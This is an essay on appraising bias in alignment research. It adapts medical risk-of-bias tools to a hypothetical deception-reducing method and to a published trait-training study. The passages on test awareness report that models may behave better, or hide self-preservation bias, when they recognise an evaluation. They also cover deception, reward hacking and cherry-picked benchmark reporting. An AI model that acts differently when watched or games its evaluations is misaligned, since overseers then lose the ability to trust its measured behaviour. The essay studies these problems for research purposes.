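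Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing test awareness didn't increase measured self-preservation in the two models it reports. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it believes they have no real consequences. The effect may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 points more likely to comply when it described a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than as a test of its boundaries.

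### Where awareness belongs in an appraisal

A model's awareness that it is being tested could be classed under contamination, outcome measurement or applicability. Outcome measurement seems the weakest choice, because a judge model may label every response correctly even if the tested model would have responded differently to a real user. It works better to apply the rule used earlier for construct validity, under which awareness counts as bias only if it affects the two compared models differently.

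Suppose recognising a test lowers either model's rate of deception from 20% to 5%. If M recognises the test more often than the baseline, the bias is:

bias = difference in recognition rates × effect of recognition

A difference of 10 percentage points would account for 1.5 of M's 8 points, and a difference of 53 would account for all 8, in which case M would be no more honest with real users. Such differences are plausible because training can change a model's awareness of being tested. Feng and colleagues found that Olmo 3's outputs expressed this awareness substantially more often after the model's final stage of reinforcement learning than after earlier post-training.

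For now, a signalling question about test awareness within the contamination domain seems more practical than a separate domain. Any awareness that both models share would be recorded under applicability. There is a good argument for a separate domain, since new prompts protect against contamination but can still look like tests. However, nearly every paper would probably get "no information" in that domain, and the available measures of awareness disagree.

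| Signalling question | Low-risk answer | High-risk answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone search the method's own training data for the test items, including paraphrases and translations? | Yes, and the few matches don't affect the result | A search found many matches, and the builders kept them in the test |
| Could the test have influenced synthetic training data or the choice of examples? | The builders finished the data before an outside team wrote the test | The builders asked for examples "like those in the benchmark" |
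| Did the method and baseline start from the same model? | Yes, from the same version | No, and only the method's model can recite test items |
| Does the effect persist on new items? | It is similar on prompts written after training | It largely disappears |
| Did both models respond similarly to signs of a test? | Removing the signs changed both by about the same amount | Only the method's model behaved worse without them |

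### What an outsider can judge

Outsiders can still answer some questions about contamination and test recognition when the training data are secret. If a laboratory confirms that M and the baseline share a starting model, outsiders can assume that much of the pretraining contamination cancels out when the two are compared. With prompt access to both models, they can write new items, vary the cues that a prompt is a test, and ask the models to recite benchmark items. Successful recitation is strong evidence of contamination, but failure to recite is weak evidence against it, especially if the model has learned to refuse to reproduce text. Outsiders can also check whether the benchmark was public before the training cut-off, though later fine-tuning may have used newer data.

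Without releasing their training data, laboratories could search it for the test items and publish the number of matches, or let an outside auditor run the search. If they do neither, the answer about overlap is "no information", which was also the usual outcome when Rezaee assessed contamination. Test developers often overlook the issue too. Yu and colleagues found that developers specify which risks are left uncovered, such as contamination, for only 34% of safety benchmarks.

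Test awareness is harder to judge without access to a model's activations, which steering and probes require. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed signs of awareness in 42.6% of cases and had a low self-preservation score of 12.7%. The researchers couldn't steer the model, so they couldn't tell whether it lacked the bias or was hiding it.

A rating of "some concerns" seems right for M. M shares a starting model with the baseline, but nobody has reported where the 200 prompts came from, what the fine-tuning data contained, or whether either model recognised the test. A 30% overlap like the one in the example would justify a high-risk rating. An outside team could test for overlap by writing 200 new prompts, half with obvious signs of a test and half modelled on real requests. Comparing the two halves would also give a first indication of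 whether M's honesty depends on recognising a test.

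## Checking for selective reporting of tasks and outcomes

Testing method M on two hundred new prompts would show whether its result holds on prompts of that kind, but not whether the builders had also tried M on eleven other kinds and left those results out because they were less favorable.

### Five kinds of omission

| What the builders leave out | Example for M | Where a reader might notice |
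|---|---|---|
| Tasks | They test M on twelve sets of prompts and report five | Sometimes in one paper, if part of a well-known benchmark is missing |
| Models | They fine-tune four models and report the one that improved most | Sometimes in one paper, if one size from a family of models is missing |
| The original metric | They set out to count every deceptive answer but report only the serious ones | Often in one paper, if the methods and results describe different measures |
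| Side effects | They don't report that M has lost ability or refuses more harmless requests | In one paper, though the reader can't tell whether they measured it |
| The whole study | M fails, so they publish nothing | Only across a literature |

Unreported side effects matter partly because they can produce the headline result. A judge model presumably doesn't label a refusal as deceptive. If the fine-tuning did nothing except make M refuse a random 40% of prompts, its deception rate would fall from 20% to 0.6 × 20% = 12%, the reported figure. If M refused only prompts on which it would otherwise have deceived, 16 refusals out of 200 would produce the same drop.

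RoB 2 covers only part of this list. Higgins and colleagues distinguish an outcome domain, such as depression, from a specific measurement of it, such as one rating scale after six weeks, and from the analysis of that measurement. Choosing the measurement or analysis that gives the most favorable result biases the trial's result, so RoB 2 covers it. Leaving out a whole outcome, such as deaths, doesn't change the result being assessed, so they leave that problem to whoever reviews all the trials together.

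By the same logic, this domain covers choosing among test sets, judge models or scoring thresholds for deception. It also covers choosing among models if the paper makes a general claim about M. Lost ability and excessive refusal are separate outcomes, and someone reviewing many studies would have to detect that they were left out. But alignment research seems to have few such reviews, so it is safer for the assessor to note unreported side effects beside the rating. The omission should count as bias if the paper claims that M does no other damage, or if refusals could have lowered the deception rate.

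Selective reporting can also make a method look worse than it is. Higgins and colleagues point out that some trialists may emphasise a harm because doing so could help them publish in a better journal. Someone trying to show that a safety method fails could likewise report only the tasks on which it fails worst.

### The best five of twelve

Suppose M has no effect, and its builders test it on twelve suites of prompts. Each measured difference has a standard error of 4 points, which is what 200 independent responses per model would give at a deception rate of 20%. The five largest of twelve standard normal draws average 1.63, 1.12, 0.79, 0.54 and 0.31, so if the builders report the best five suites:

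expected average gain = 4 × (1.63 + 1.12 + 0.79 + 0.54 + 0.31) ÷ 5 = 3.5 points

The other seven suites would show an average loss of 2.5 points. The chance that at least one of the twelve is significantly favourable is 1 − 0.975¹² = 26%.

| Suites reported, out of twelve | Average apparent gain | Gain that would look significant |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 6.5 points | 7.8 points |
| Best 3 | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
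| Best 5 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Best 8 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Best 10 | 1.1 points | 2.5 points |
| All 12 | 0 points | 2.3 points |

The last column shows what a reader would calculate without knowing about the missing suites. With three or five suites, a useless method would show a "significant" average gain about half the time. M's paper reports only one set of prompts. If that set was the best of twelve, luck alone would produce a drop of at least 8 points about 24% of the time.

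These figures assume that the errors are independent. All twelve suites test the same fine-tuned model, so some of the error is probably shared, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 3.5 points to 2.5. Real differences between suites would increase the apparent gain. If M's true effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best five suites would show an average gain of 5 points. Half of that gain would be real on those five suites, but M would still do nothing for deception in general. But when builders choose the best of several versions of M, users of that version get the real part of its lead.

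An assessor who knows that suites are missing can work out how bad those results would have to be to cancel the reported ones:

average on missing suites = −(suites reported × average gain) ÷ suites missing

If five reported suites show an average gain of 3.5 points, the seven missing suites would need to average −2.5 to cancel it, which is plausible. If the average gain were 30 points, they would need to average about −21. Selective reporting might then have exaggerated the effect, but it could hardly account for all of it.

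Forecasting research shows how much the choice of data sets can change a method's ranking. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 methods on 13 data sets, then searched for the four data sets on which each method ranked best. With four data sets, a typical number for papers in that field, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could make the top three. Using six data sets instead of three cut the risk of wrongly naming a method the best by about 40%. The 46% and 77% figures show what a researcher could do by choosing among the 715 possible sets of four, not how often researchers do it.

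*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how selecting data sets can make a bad method look good. The method discards the first quarter of each time series before comparing it with others. Results on the full archive confirm that this is a bad idea, but the method beats the baseline on all 20 hand-picked data sets. An outsider has almost no way to know whether researchers chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

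### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A well-known recent dispute about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The votes determine a public leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers privately tested many unreleased models there and could publish only the score of the version they preferred. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the site's vision leaderboard.

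Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much any developer gained. They ran a small experiment instead. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the intervals for the identical copies overlap. They do, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because noise in the scores is what inflates the result when only the best of several is reported. If the published ranges of about 21 points either way are 95% intervals, reporting the higher of two identical copies' scores would add about 6 points on average.

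LMArena, which runs the site, has a better argument about what happens after release. It estimates that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would shrink towards zero as new users voted. It also says its policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several critics worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

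New votes serve the same purpose as a fresh test set. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets developers test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If they then release one, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked for a stricter policy under which every score would be published permanently.

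Fresh votes are probably enough to rank a released model, but a claim about a training method would still need the average over every attempt, just as it needs the average over every seed.

Developers can also mix results from different models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". An assessor should therefore check that a single version of M produced all the figures in a paper, including those for side effects.

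### What model releases leave out

Gaps in published results are common but hard to interpret. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found results for only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Many of these gaps must have causes other than selective reporting, since nobody would run every old or obscure benchmark on every model. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published score on a widely used science test for two Indian models, and the public record didn't show whether the developers had skipped the test or withheld the result.

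Some of the missing scores can be predicted. On a smaller, denser set of models and benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores from a program and had it estimate them from the rest. Its median error was 4.6 points, which is too imprecise to expose a hidden loss of a few points. They could also check the estimates only against published scores. If developers withhold scores that are unexpectedly bad, the program's estimates of those scores will be too favorable.

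Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, provide the closest evidence on unreported side effects. They compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 later sources, most from third parties. The developers' own reporting on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact was sparse and often superficial. Their reporting on bias and environmental impact was also declining. In interviews, developers indicated that these disclosures were a low priority unless they helped a product's adoption or a rule required them.

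Most of these gaps could be due to low priority, without anyone hiding a bad result. The same may be true when an alignment paper doesn't report refusals, but readers lack the information either way. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for alignment papers. Navaie's audit of eight papers was too small and too strict to serve as one.

### Studies that nobody published

Boulesteix and colleagues imagine a lucky team whose rivals don't report their failures. Such a team could report a large effect. Suppose 40 teams test a useless method, each with a standard error of 4 points, and publish only significant gains. On average, one team will publish, with an expected gain of 9.4 points. If every team used four times as many prompts, the standard error would fall to 2 points and the expected published gain to 4.7. Small studies in such a literature will therefore tend to report larger effects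 than big ones.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, examined this pattern in research that uses machine learning to diagnose brain disorders. Reported accuracy fell as sample size grew, although more data should make a properly trained model better, or at least no worse. They built a statistical model in which teams overfit to their data and publish only results above a threshold, then used it to estimate the accuracy that the methods could really reach. They compared the estimates with later, larger studies:

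| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84% to 96%) | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70% to 81%) | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80% to 93%) | 75% |

The results of two of the three large studies fell within the intervals. The estimate for autism still seems too high, so corrections for unpublished failures are sometimes too small.

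Overfitting, which is also worse in small studies, can produce the same pattern as unpublished failures. Reporting bias and weak baselines may both help explain why 76 of the 82 articles on fluid equations were favourable. Checks like these need dozens of comparable studies, which few alignment methods are likely to have. An assessor shouldn't lower the rating of a single paper because other teams might have failed, but anyone pooling studies of M should look for the pattern.

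### Comparing the report with a dated plan

Reviewers using RoB 2 check for selective reporting mainly by comparing the reported result with the plan that the trialists fixed before they saw unblinded outcomes. This comparison is inconclusive if the plan is too vague. For example, if the plan lists "pain" as an outcome but doesn't specify a scale or time point, the trialists could still choose the most favourable of each.

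A plan for M would need to name the suites, the models, the judge and its scoring threshold, and the side effects. Even the choice of judge can inflate the result. If the errors in two judges' measured drops are correlated at 0.8, reporting the larger drop adds about 1 point to the result on average.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes preregistration as recording a study plan on a public platform that stamps the date, then following the plan as closely as possible and reporting any departures. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposes questions that such a plan should answer for several kinds of NLP study.

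A registered report goes further than preregistration because reviewers decide whether to accept a study before anyone runs the experiments. Researchers know that a disappointing result will still be published, so this also addresses the problem of unpublished failures, which preregistration alone may not prevent. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) credits registered reports with increasing the publication of null findings in psychology.

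Machine learning has little experience with pre-registration or registered reports. NeurIPS hosted "pre-registration" workshops in 2020 and 2021, but *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that they used registered reports, which are harder to organise because they need qualified reviewers at the planning stage. No figures appear to exist on whether the workshops changed what researchers reported. The case for dated plans in alignment research therefore rests on experience in other fields and on the fact that reporting only the best of many results tends to make a method look better than it is.

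*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found wide variation in how developers report tests of chemical and biological risk. It recommends that developers publicly preregister examples of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, so that they can't decide afterwards that a worrying score was acceptable.

A date-stamped plan is weaker evidence against selective reporting in AI research than in medicine. A drug trial takes months or years, so it is hard to finish one and then register its plan as if it hadn't started. But researchers could test an alignment method on 200 prompts in the morning and register the plan that afternoon. The plan is more convincing if it commits the researchers to prompts they don't have yet, such as a set that an outside team will write later.

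### What to check when there is no plan

Most alignment papers probably won't have a plan. Assessors using RoB 2 often have the same problem. Higgins and colleagues suggest comparing an article's methods section with its results, and comparing different papers about the same trial. Cochrane's guidance sheet (2019) lists other possible sources, including conference abstracts, grant summaries and personal communication with the trialists. Three substitutes for a plan seem particularly useful for alignment papers.

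The first is a list of standard test suites for each kind of claim, like the list of required baselines. For a method that reduces deception, it might include two established tests of honesty, a general exam and a set of harmless requests that the model should answer. An assessor could then see what was missing and ask why. Developers will train with the listed suites in mind, so the list's maintainers should replace the suites regularly.

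Earlier versions of a paper can show which tasks or outcomes were added or dropped. If a preprint reports eight evaluation suites and the final version reports five, the assessor can look up the missing three in the preprint. Additions are usually less worrying, because reviewers often ask for them.

The code repository may contain scripts, settings or result files for tests that the paper doesn't mention. A leftover script shows that someone prepared a test, but not that they ran it. Researchers can also remove files before they release a repository, so finding no leftover files is only weak evidence that the paper reports every test.

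| Signalling question | Low-risk answer | High-risk answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the builders fix the suites, models and metrics before seeing results? | A dated plan matches the paper, or the paper explains every difference | The paper drops suites that the plan promised |
| Does the paper report every suite and model that they tested? | It has a full table, including the failures | The repository holds results for suites that the paper doesn't mention |
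| Did they keep the same metric and threshold throughout? | The methods section and all versions of the paper agree | The threshold changes between versions, and the effect grows |
| Did they report lost ability and refusals for the same version of the model? | Both appear beside the main result | The paper claims "no loss of ability" after one easy exam |

Asking about specific suites and files should also help the domain to distinguish between papers, which ECAISA's standard for full reporting failed to do.

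M's paper is rated "some concerns" because it has no plan, reports one set of prompts of unknown origin, and doesn't give a refusal rate. If result files for eleven other suites turned up, the rating would rise to high risk. The builders could add a table of refusals without running new experiments, because they already have all 400 responses.

### Research that nobody could have planned

Researchers can explore freely and still plan the final test. Many will object that they can't plan exploratory work, because someone who finds an unexpected pattern in a model's activations couldn't have named the right test in advance. They will add that penalizing such discoveries would do more harm than selective reporting does. These are good arguments against making preregistration compulsory for every experiment.

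M's builders could try all twelve suites, find that M seems to help on five, and label those results as exploratory. They could then write down a prediction for the five suites and test it once on 200 fresh prompts from each. If M has no effect, the expected gain in the second test is zero, however good the first results looked. The test would take 2,000 responses, and the average gain across the five suites would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points.

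The assessor would rate only the second, confirmatory result, and the claim would have to be about those five kinds of prompt rather than deception in general. A paper with only exploratory results can still be a useful source of ideas, but it has no confirmatory result to rate. If the abstract states that "M reduces deception", the assessor should treat the result as confirmatory, even if a paragraph near the end describes the work as exploratory.

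## Combining the domains into one judgement

Method M now has a rating in all six domains. But the method and its faults are invented, so a published study is a better test of whether assessors can use the domains.

### A published claim from start to finish

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that a small change in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, made a model behave better in general. They trained two versions from the same starting model with equal compute. The baseline learned only from standard training data. For the other, they replaced 5% of those data with synthetic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

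The result being judged is the trait-trained model's average gain of 9.1 percentage points over the other version across 53 evaluations. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them. The evaluations cover deception, reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored), health advice and more, so the average describes overall performance, not deception in particular.

In the table, "no information" means that the paper's main text doesn't give the answer, although the appendices might.

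| Domain | Signalling question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Did someone with no stake choose the test? | Probably no | OpenAI staff chose the evaluations, although outside researchers built many of them |
| | Did both models get the same care? | Probably yes | Same compute, evaluations and final training step |
| | Could the scorer tell the models apart? | No information | |
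| | Could the builders' employer have blocked the report? | Probably yes | All eight authors list OpenAI as their affiliation |
| Settings, seeds and prompts | Did the builders make their choices without seeing test results? | No information | |
| | Does the record show how many versions they tried? | No information | |
| | Did they fix seeds and prompts in advance? | No information | |
| | Does the paper show the spread between runs? | No | The error bars cover samples, not training runs |
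| Baselines | Did they test the simple alternatives? | Probably no | They tested a reward for general helpfulness, but no system prompt across the 53 evaluations |
| | Did they give a good reason for any omission? | No | They don't discuss prompting as an alternative |
| | Did each alternative get as many attempts? | No information | |
| | Does the baseline perform as well as in other work? | No information | The main text doesn't name the starting model |
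| | Did both sides have the same resources? | Yes | Same starting model and compute |
| | Did they compare the models at equal side effects? | No | The trained model refused more often, though a separate analysis leaves refusals out |
| Elicitation | Does the paper state the budget? | No information | |
| | Did the testers show that their techniques work? | Yes | A harmful prompt cut the baseline's score by 25 points |
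| | Did they have enough access? | Yes | They could prompt and retrain the models |
| | Did they decide in advance when to stop? | No information | |
| | Did both models get the same search? | Probably yes | Both got the same harmful prompts |
| Contamination and test recognition | Did anyone search the training data for test items? | No information | |
| | Could the tests have influenced the training data? | Probably yes | The builders studied alignment evaluations before designing the data |
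| | Did both models start from the same model? | Yes | The paper confirms this |
| | Does the effect persist on newly written items? | No information | |
| | Did both models respond similarly to signs of a test? | No information | |
| Selective reporting | Did the builders fix the evaluations in advance? | No information | |
| | Does the paper report every evaluation they ran? | No information | It mentions ten "retained" health evaluations, but not how many they dropped |
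| | Did they keep the same metrics throughout? | No information | |
| | Did they report refusals and lost ability? | Yes | Both, for the trait-trained model |

The rating for **independence** is "some concerns". Several of the builders also helped to create HealthBench, one of the evaluations. But physicians wrote its scoring rubrics and outsiders built many of the other tests, so these builders had less freedom to shape the evaluations than M's builders did. The main worry is that a grader might have had information about which model it was scoring. Any bias would probably favour the trained model.

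The settings, seeds and prompts domain gets a rating of "some concerns" because the paper appears to compare one training run with another. If average scores had a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, the gap between two runs would have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. A gain of 9.1 points would then be unusual but could still happen by chance.

In one of the ability tests, the trait-trained model solved 30.5% of a set of software engineering tasks, while the baseline solved 23.4%. Jagadeesh and colleagues take this as evidence that the training did no harm. But the result is odd, because conversations about honesty and caution aren't an obvious way to teach programming. Perhaps the baseline run turned out badly.

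One of the paper's controls makes it less likely that a bad baseline run explains the result. The builders trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model showed no significant improvement over the baseline on ten representative evaluations, though a bad baseline run should have made it look good too. A second baseline run would still help. The builders also used the final training step for the comparison, so they could not pick the best checkpoint.

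**Baselines: some concerns.** The helpfulness control is close to a placebo, and few alignment papers seem to include anything as good. The obvious omission is a plain system prompt. By chance, the paper contains a partial substitute, because the builders tried a prompt that encouraged careful medical guidance on five health and mental-health evaluations:

| Average score | Standard prompt | Careful-guidance prompt |
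|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.395 | 0.483 |
| Trait-trained model | 0.455 | 0.548 |

The prompt alone added 8.8 points and the training alone added 6.0, so someone who only wanted better health advice would have done better with the prompt. But the training added another 6.5 points when both models had the prompt, so it wasn't redundant. That is why this domain doesn't get the high-risk rating that M got. The prompt suited these evaluations unusually well, and might do little to stop reward hacking in code.

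An assessor could reasonably rate elicitation **low risk**, although the missing budget and stopping rule would normally suggest "some concerns". When the builders told both models to give bad medical guidance, the trained model's lead on the same five evaluations grew from 6 points to 19. Weak elicitation may therefore have understated the benefit, at least for health.

The rating for contamination and test recognition is "some concerns". The builders knew what alignment evaluations look for when they designed the training conversations. To check whether shared topics explained the gains, they trained a model only on health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 points on average, and these included tests of deception and reward hacking in code. Copied topics are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the model may still have learned what automated graders score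 highly.

Whether the trained model recognised the tests is harder to say. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts derived from real users' traffic, which should look much less like tests. The trained model did better on 14 of the 16, but its average gain was only 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 must therefore have been:

(53 × 9.1 − 16 × 3.6) ÷ 37 = 11.5 points

If the training's true effect were 3.6 points everywhere, 5.5 of the reported 9.1 points would be bias. That is probably too pessimistic, since real conversations may contain fewer chances to misbehave and so leave less room for improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that evaluation awareness may have contributed. They could have counted how often each model's reasoning mentioned a test, but the main text reports no such count. Models recognizing the test may explain part of the effect, but it can't easily explain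 the gain on real users' prompts.

**Selective reporting is low risk.** This is another override, because three of the four answers are "no information". But the paper gives the number of failures, including three evaluations on which the trained model did significantly worse. If the builders had left out 20 evaluations, those would need an average loss of 24 points to cancel the gain. Leaving out ten with no gain would have raised the average only from 7.7 to 9.1.

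The builders also reported refusals, which M's builders didn't. The trained model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, against 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, against 1.5%. On prompts that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. This comparison is useful but may overstate the trained model's advantage, because it would leave out many of that model's worst answers if the model refused mainly where it would otherwise have answered badly.

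Another result in the same paper deserves a worse rating. After further training on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model lost about 10 points on three broader alignment evaluations, while a comparison model lost 36. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. The baseline domain would therefore be high risk for a claim that trait training provides this protection.

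### From six ratings to one

| Domain | Method M | Trait training | Likely direction for trait training | "No information" for trait training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Some concerns | Some concerns | Favours the method | 1 of 4 |
| Settings, seeds and prompts | Some concerns | Some concerns | Favours the method | 3 of 4 |
| Baselines | High risk | Some concerns | Favours the method | 2 of 6 |
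| Elicitation | Some concerns | Low risk | May understate the benefit | 2 of 5 |
| Contamination and test recognition | Some concerns | Some concerns | Favours the method | 3 of 5 |
| Selective reporting | Some concerns | Low risk | Favours the method | 3 of 4 |
| Overall | High risk | Some concerns | Favours the method | 14 of 28 |

The last row follows the rule in RoB 2, under which one high-risk domain makes the whole result high risk, and a result is low risk only if every domain is (as summarised in Smyrnis, Smyrnis and Smyrnis, 2025, *Add-On Pharmacotherapy in Schizophrenia*). Assessors may also choose "high risk" when several domains with "some concerns" add up to serious doubt. A high-risk rating seems too harsh for the trait training, because its controls and the tests on real users' prompts all support the same conclusion. There is more doubt about the size of the gain than about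 whether it exists.

The worst-domain rule makes sense because good practice in one domain can't undo bias in another. If a lenient judge model produced M's whole effect, a dated plan and a strong baseline wouldn't make the effect real.

A summed score can hide a fatal flaw. Suppose low risk counts as 0, some concerns as 1 and high risk as 2. A paper with a fatally biased judge and no other fault would score 2, while the trait training would score 4 and look worse. Summing also weights all domains equally, although their importance depends on the claim. For example, a leaked test set matters a lot for a benchmark score but hardly at all if the evaluators wrote new prompts.

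Medical researchers have largely turned against summary scores. *Common challenges and suggestions for risk of bias tool development* (Tomlinson, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the LATITUDES Network, an online library of appraisal tools that lists a tool as "key" only if it avoids summary numerical scores. Such scores can also vary between assessors. When researchers calculated them from the QUADAS-2 tool, agreement was poor, at 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

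One weakness of the worst-domain rule is that a paper with one serious fault gets the same rating as a paper with six. Users of PROBAST, the predecessor of PROBAST+AI, complained about this in two of the studies that Tomlinson and colleagues reviewed. The rule also becomes stricter as a tool gains domains. In the 521 trial reports that Chintalapati and colleagues collected, no single domain had more than 63 high-risk ratings, but 156 reports were high risk overall and only 64 were low risk. With six domains, even fewer alignment papers would probably be rated low risk.

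The best solution is to publish all six domain ratings alongside the overall rating and name the domain that determined it. Readers could then see that M's main problem is a missing baseline, which its builders could fix in a day.

Applicability should stay out of the combined rating. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's early training. The model then chose the misaligned option in 9% of test questions instead of 45%. They had generated about 2,800 documents for each of these questions, which raises a serious concern about contamination. They also tested held-back questions with no matching documents, and on those the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The drop was 36 points with matching documents and 34 points without, so the bias from overlap was only about 2 points.

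A result with little bias may still not carry over to other settings. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used a related method to teach a model to put a charter of rules ahead of profit. The model followed the charter 90% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning, but 13% of the time when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit. In ordinary conversation, the two versions still endorsed the charter about equally. These results give a reason to doubt that such training would survive a messier process. The study didn't replicate Tice's experiment, and it gives no reason to rate that experiment as biased.

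### Why the inflations for method M can't be added

Earlier examples put a number on several faults that M might have:

| Assumed fault | Share of M's 8-point drop |
|---|---|
| The judge model excuses one in five of M's deceptive answers | 3.0 points |
| The builders picked the best of ten equally good versions | 4.4 points |
| A system prompt would have achieved part of the drop | 5.0 points |
| 30% of the test prompts overlap with M's training data | 4.3 points |
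| M recognises tests 10 percentage points more often | 1.5 points |
| The builders reported the best of twelve sets of prompts | 6.5 points |

The figures add up to 24.7 points. Subtracting that from 8 would suggest that M made the model almost 17 points more deceptive, which is absurd. The total is too high because each figure is calculated as if its fault were the only one, and several figures count the same points.

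Picking the best version of a method and picking the best set of prompts can both inflate a score through luck, for example. Suppose a builder tests ten versions on twelve prompt sets, and each combination has an independent error of 4 points. The best of all 120 combinations would look about 10.3 points too good, or less if the errors were related. That is smaller than the 12.7 points we would get by adding the separate effects of picking the best version (6.2) and the best prompt set (6.5).

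Other faults make each other worse. If the judge excuses one in five of M's deceptive answers, M's true rate on the test is 15%, not 12%. If 30% of the prompts also overlap with the training data, and M really deceives on 2% of those, its rate on new prompts is:

(15% − 0.3 × 2%) ÷ 0.7 = 20.6%

M would then be slightly worse than the baseline's 20%. The combined bias is 8.6 points, although the separate figures add up to only 7.3. The judge's leniency adds more bias here because all the excused answers that matter are in the clean 70% of prompts.

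The system prompt's 5 points come from comparing M with the prompted model, not from an error in M's measured rate. A judge that misreads M's answers might also misread the prompted model's.

An assessor should therefore use these figures to decide which faults could matter, then recalculate the effect from the responses with several faults corrected together. A new test would be better still, because it could deal with most of the faults in the table at once. An outside team would write 200 prompts and collect one response to each from M, the original model and the original model with a good system prompt. Blinded graders would score all 600 responses, and the team would publish whatever it found.

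### How far assessors agree

Two of the ratings for the trait training depended on overrides, and another assessor might reasonably have refused both. The overall rating would have stayed the same, but assessors using medical tools often disagree about that as well. Tomlinson and colleagues found 13 studies of four tools. Some of the results for overall ratings were:

| Tool | Agreement at first | After training or written project guidance |
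|---|---|---|
| RoB 2, one study | kappa 0.16 | not tested |
| RoB 2, another study | kappa −0.15 | kappa 0.42 |
| PROBAST, one study | kappa 0.33 | not tested |
| PROBAST, another study | AC1 0.07 | AC1 0.48 |
| ROBINS-I, for non-randomised studies | AC1 0.00 | AC1 0.38 |

(AC1 is another measure of agreement beyond chance. Two other studies of ROBINS-I found better agreement, at around 0.6.)

A kappa of −0.15 means the assessors agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Nearly uniform ratings can also produce a low kappa, as they may have for Király and colleagues' reviewers. In the PROBAST study with a kappa of 0.33, the two assessors agreed on 90% of ratings, but they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. The same could happen with alignment papers if most are high risk, so anyone testing a new tool should publish the raw ratings as well as kappa.

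Written guidance for a particular project seems to help. In the RoB 2 study where agreement rose to 0.42, the guidance also cut the average time per trial from 168 minutes to 41. The assessors needed 40 hours to write it, so the time saved would exceed the time spent writing after about 19 assessments. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. That team was also taking part in a Cochrane pilot and had contact with the tool's developers, which most users don't have.

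Full assessments can take a lot of staff time. In another study, two assessments and a consensus meeting took about six hours per trial, or 591 hours for 99 trials. Alignment papers would probably take longer at first, since assessors would need to read code as well as text.

Assessors using RoB 2 and ROBINS-I struggled most with the domain on deviations from the intended treatment, because they had to decide which departures from the plan were normal practice and whether they had affected the outcome. The closest question for alignment is whether the builders gave both models equal care, and it will probably be difficult for the same reason. Users also wanted examples of borderline cases, because the official guidance mostly described obvious ones. A guide for alignment papers should therefore include cases like a baseline with half as many tuning runs, or a judge that can guess the model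 60% of the time.

Medical tools can still be useful, because assessors who disagree about a rating may find the same fault, and a written reason lets readers decide for themselves. But one person's rating of an alignment paper, including the one above, is an opinion that a second assessor needs to check.

### Whether language models can do the rating

A language model could reduce the cost, and researchers have tested this on medical trials. Chintalapati and colleagues compared four models with human experts on the RoB 2 signalling questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best when it had the full paper, with an F1 score of 0.71. (F1 combines how many of the right answers a model finds with how many of its answers are right, and 1 is perfect.)

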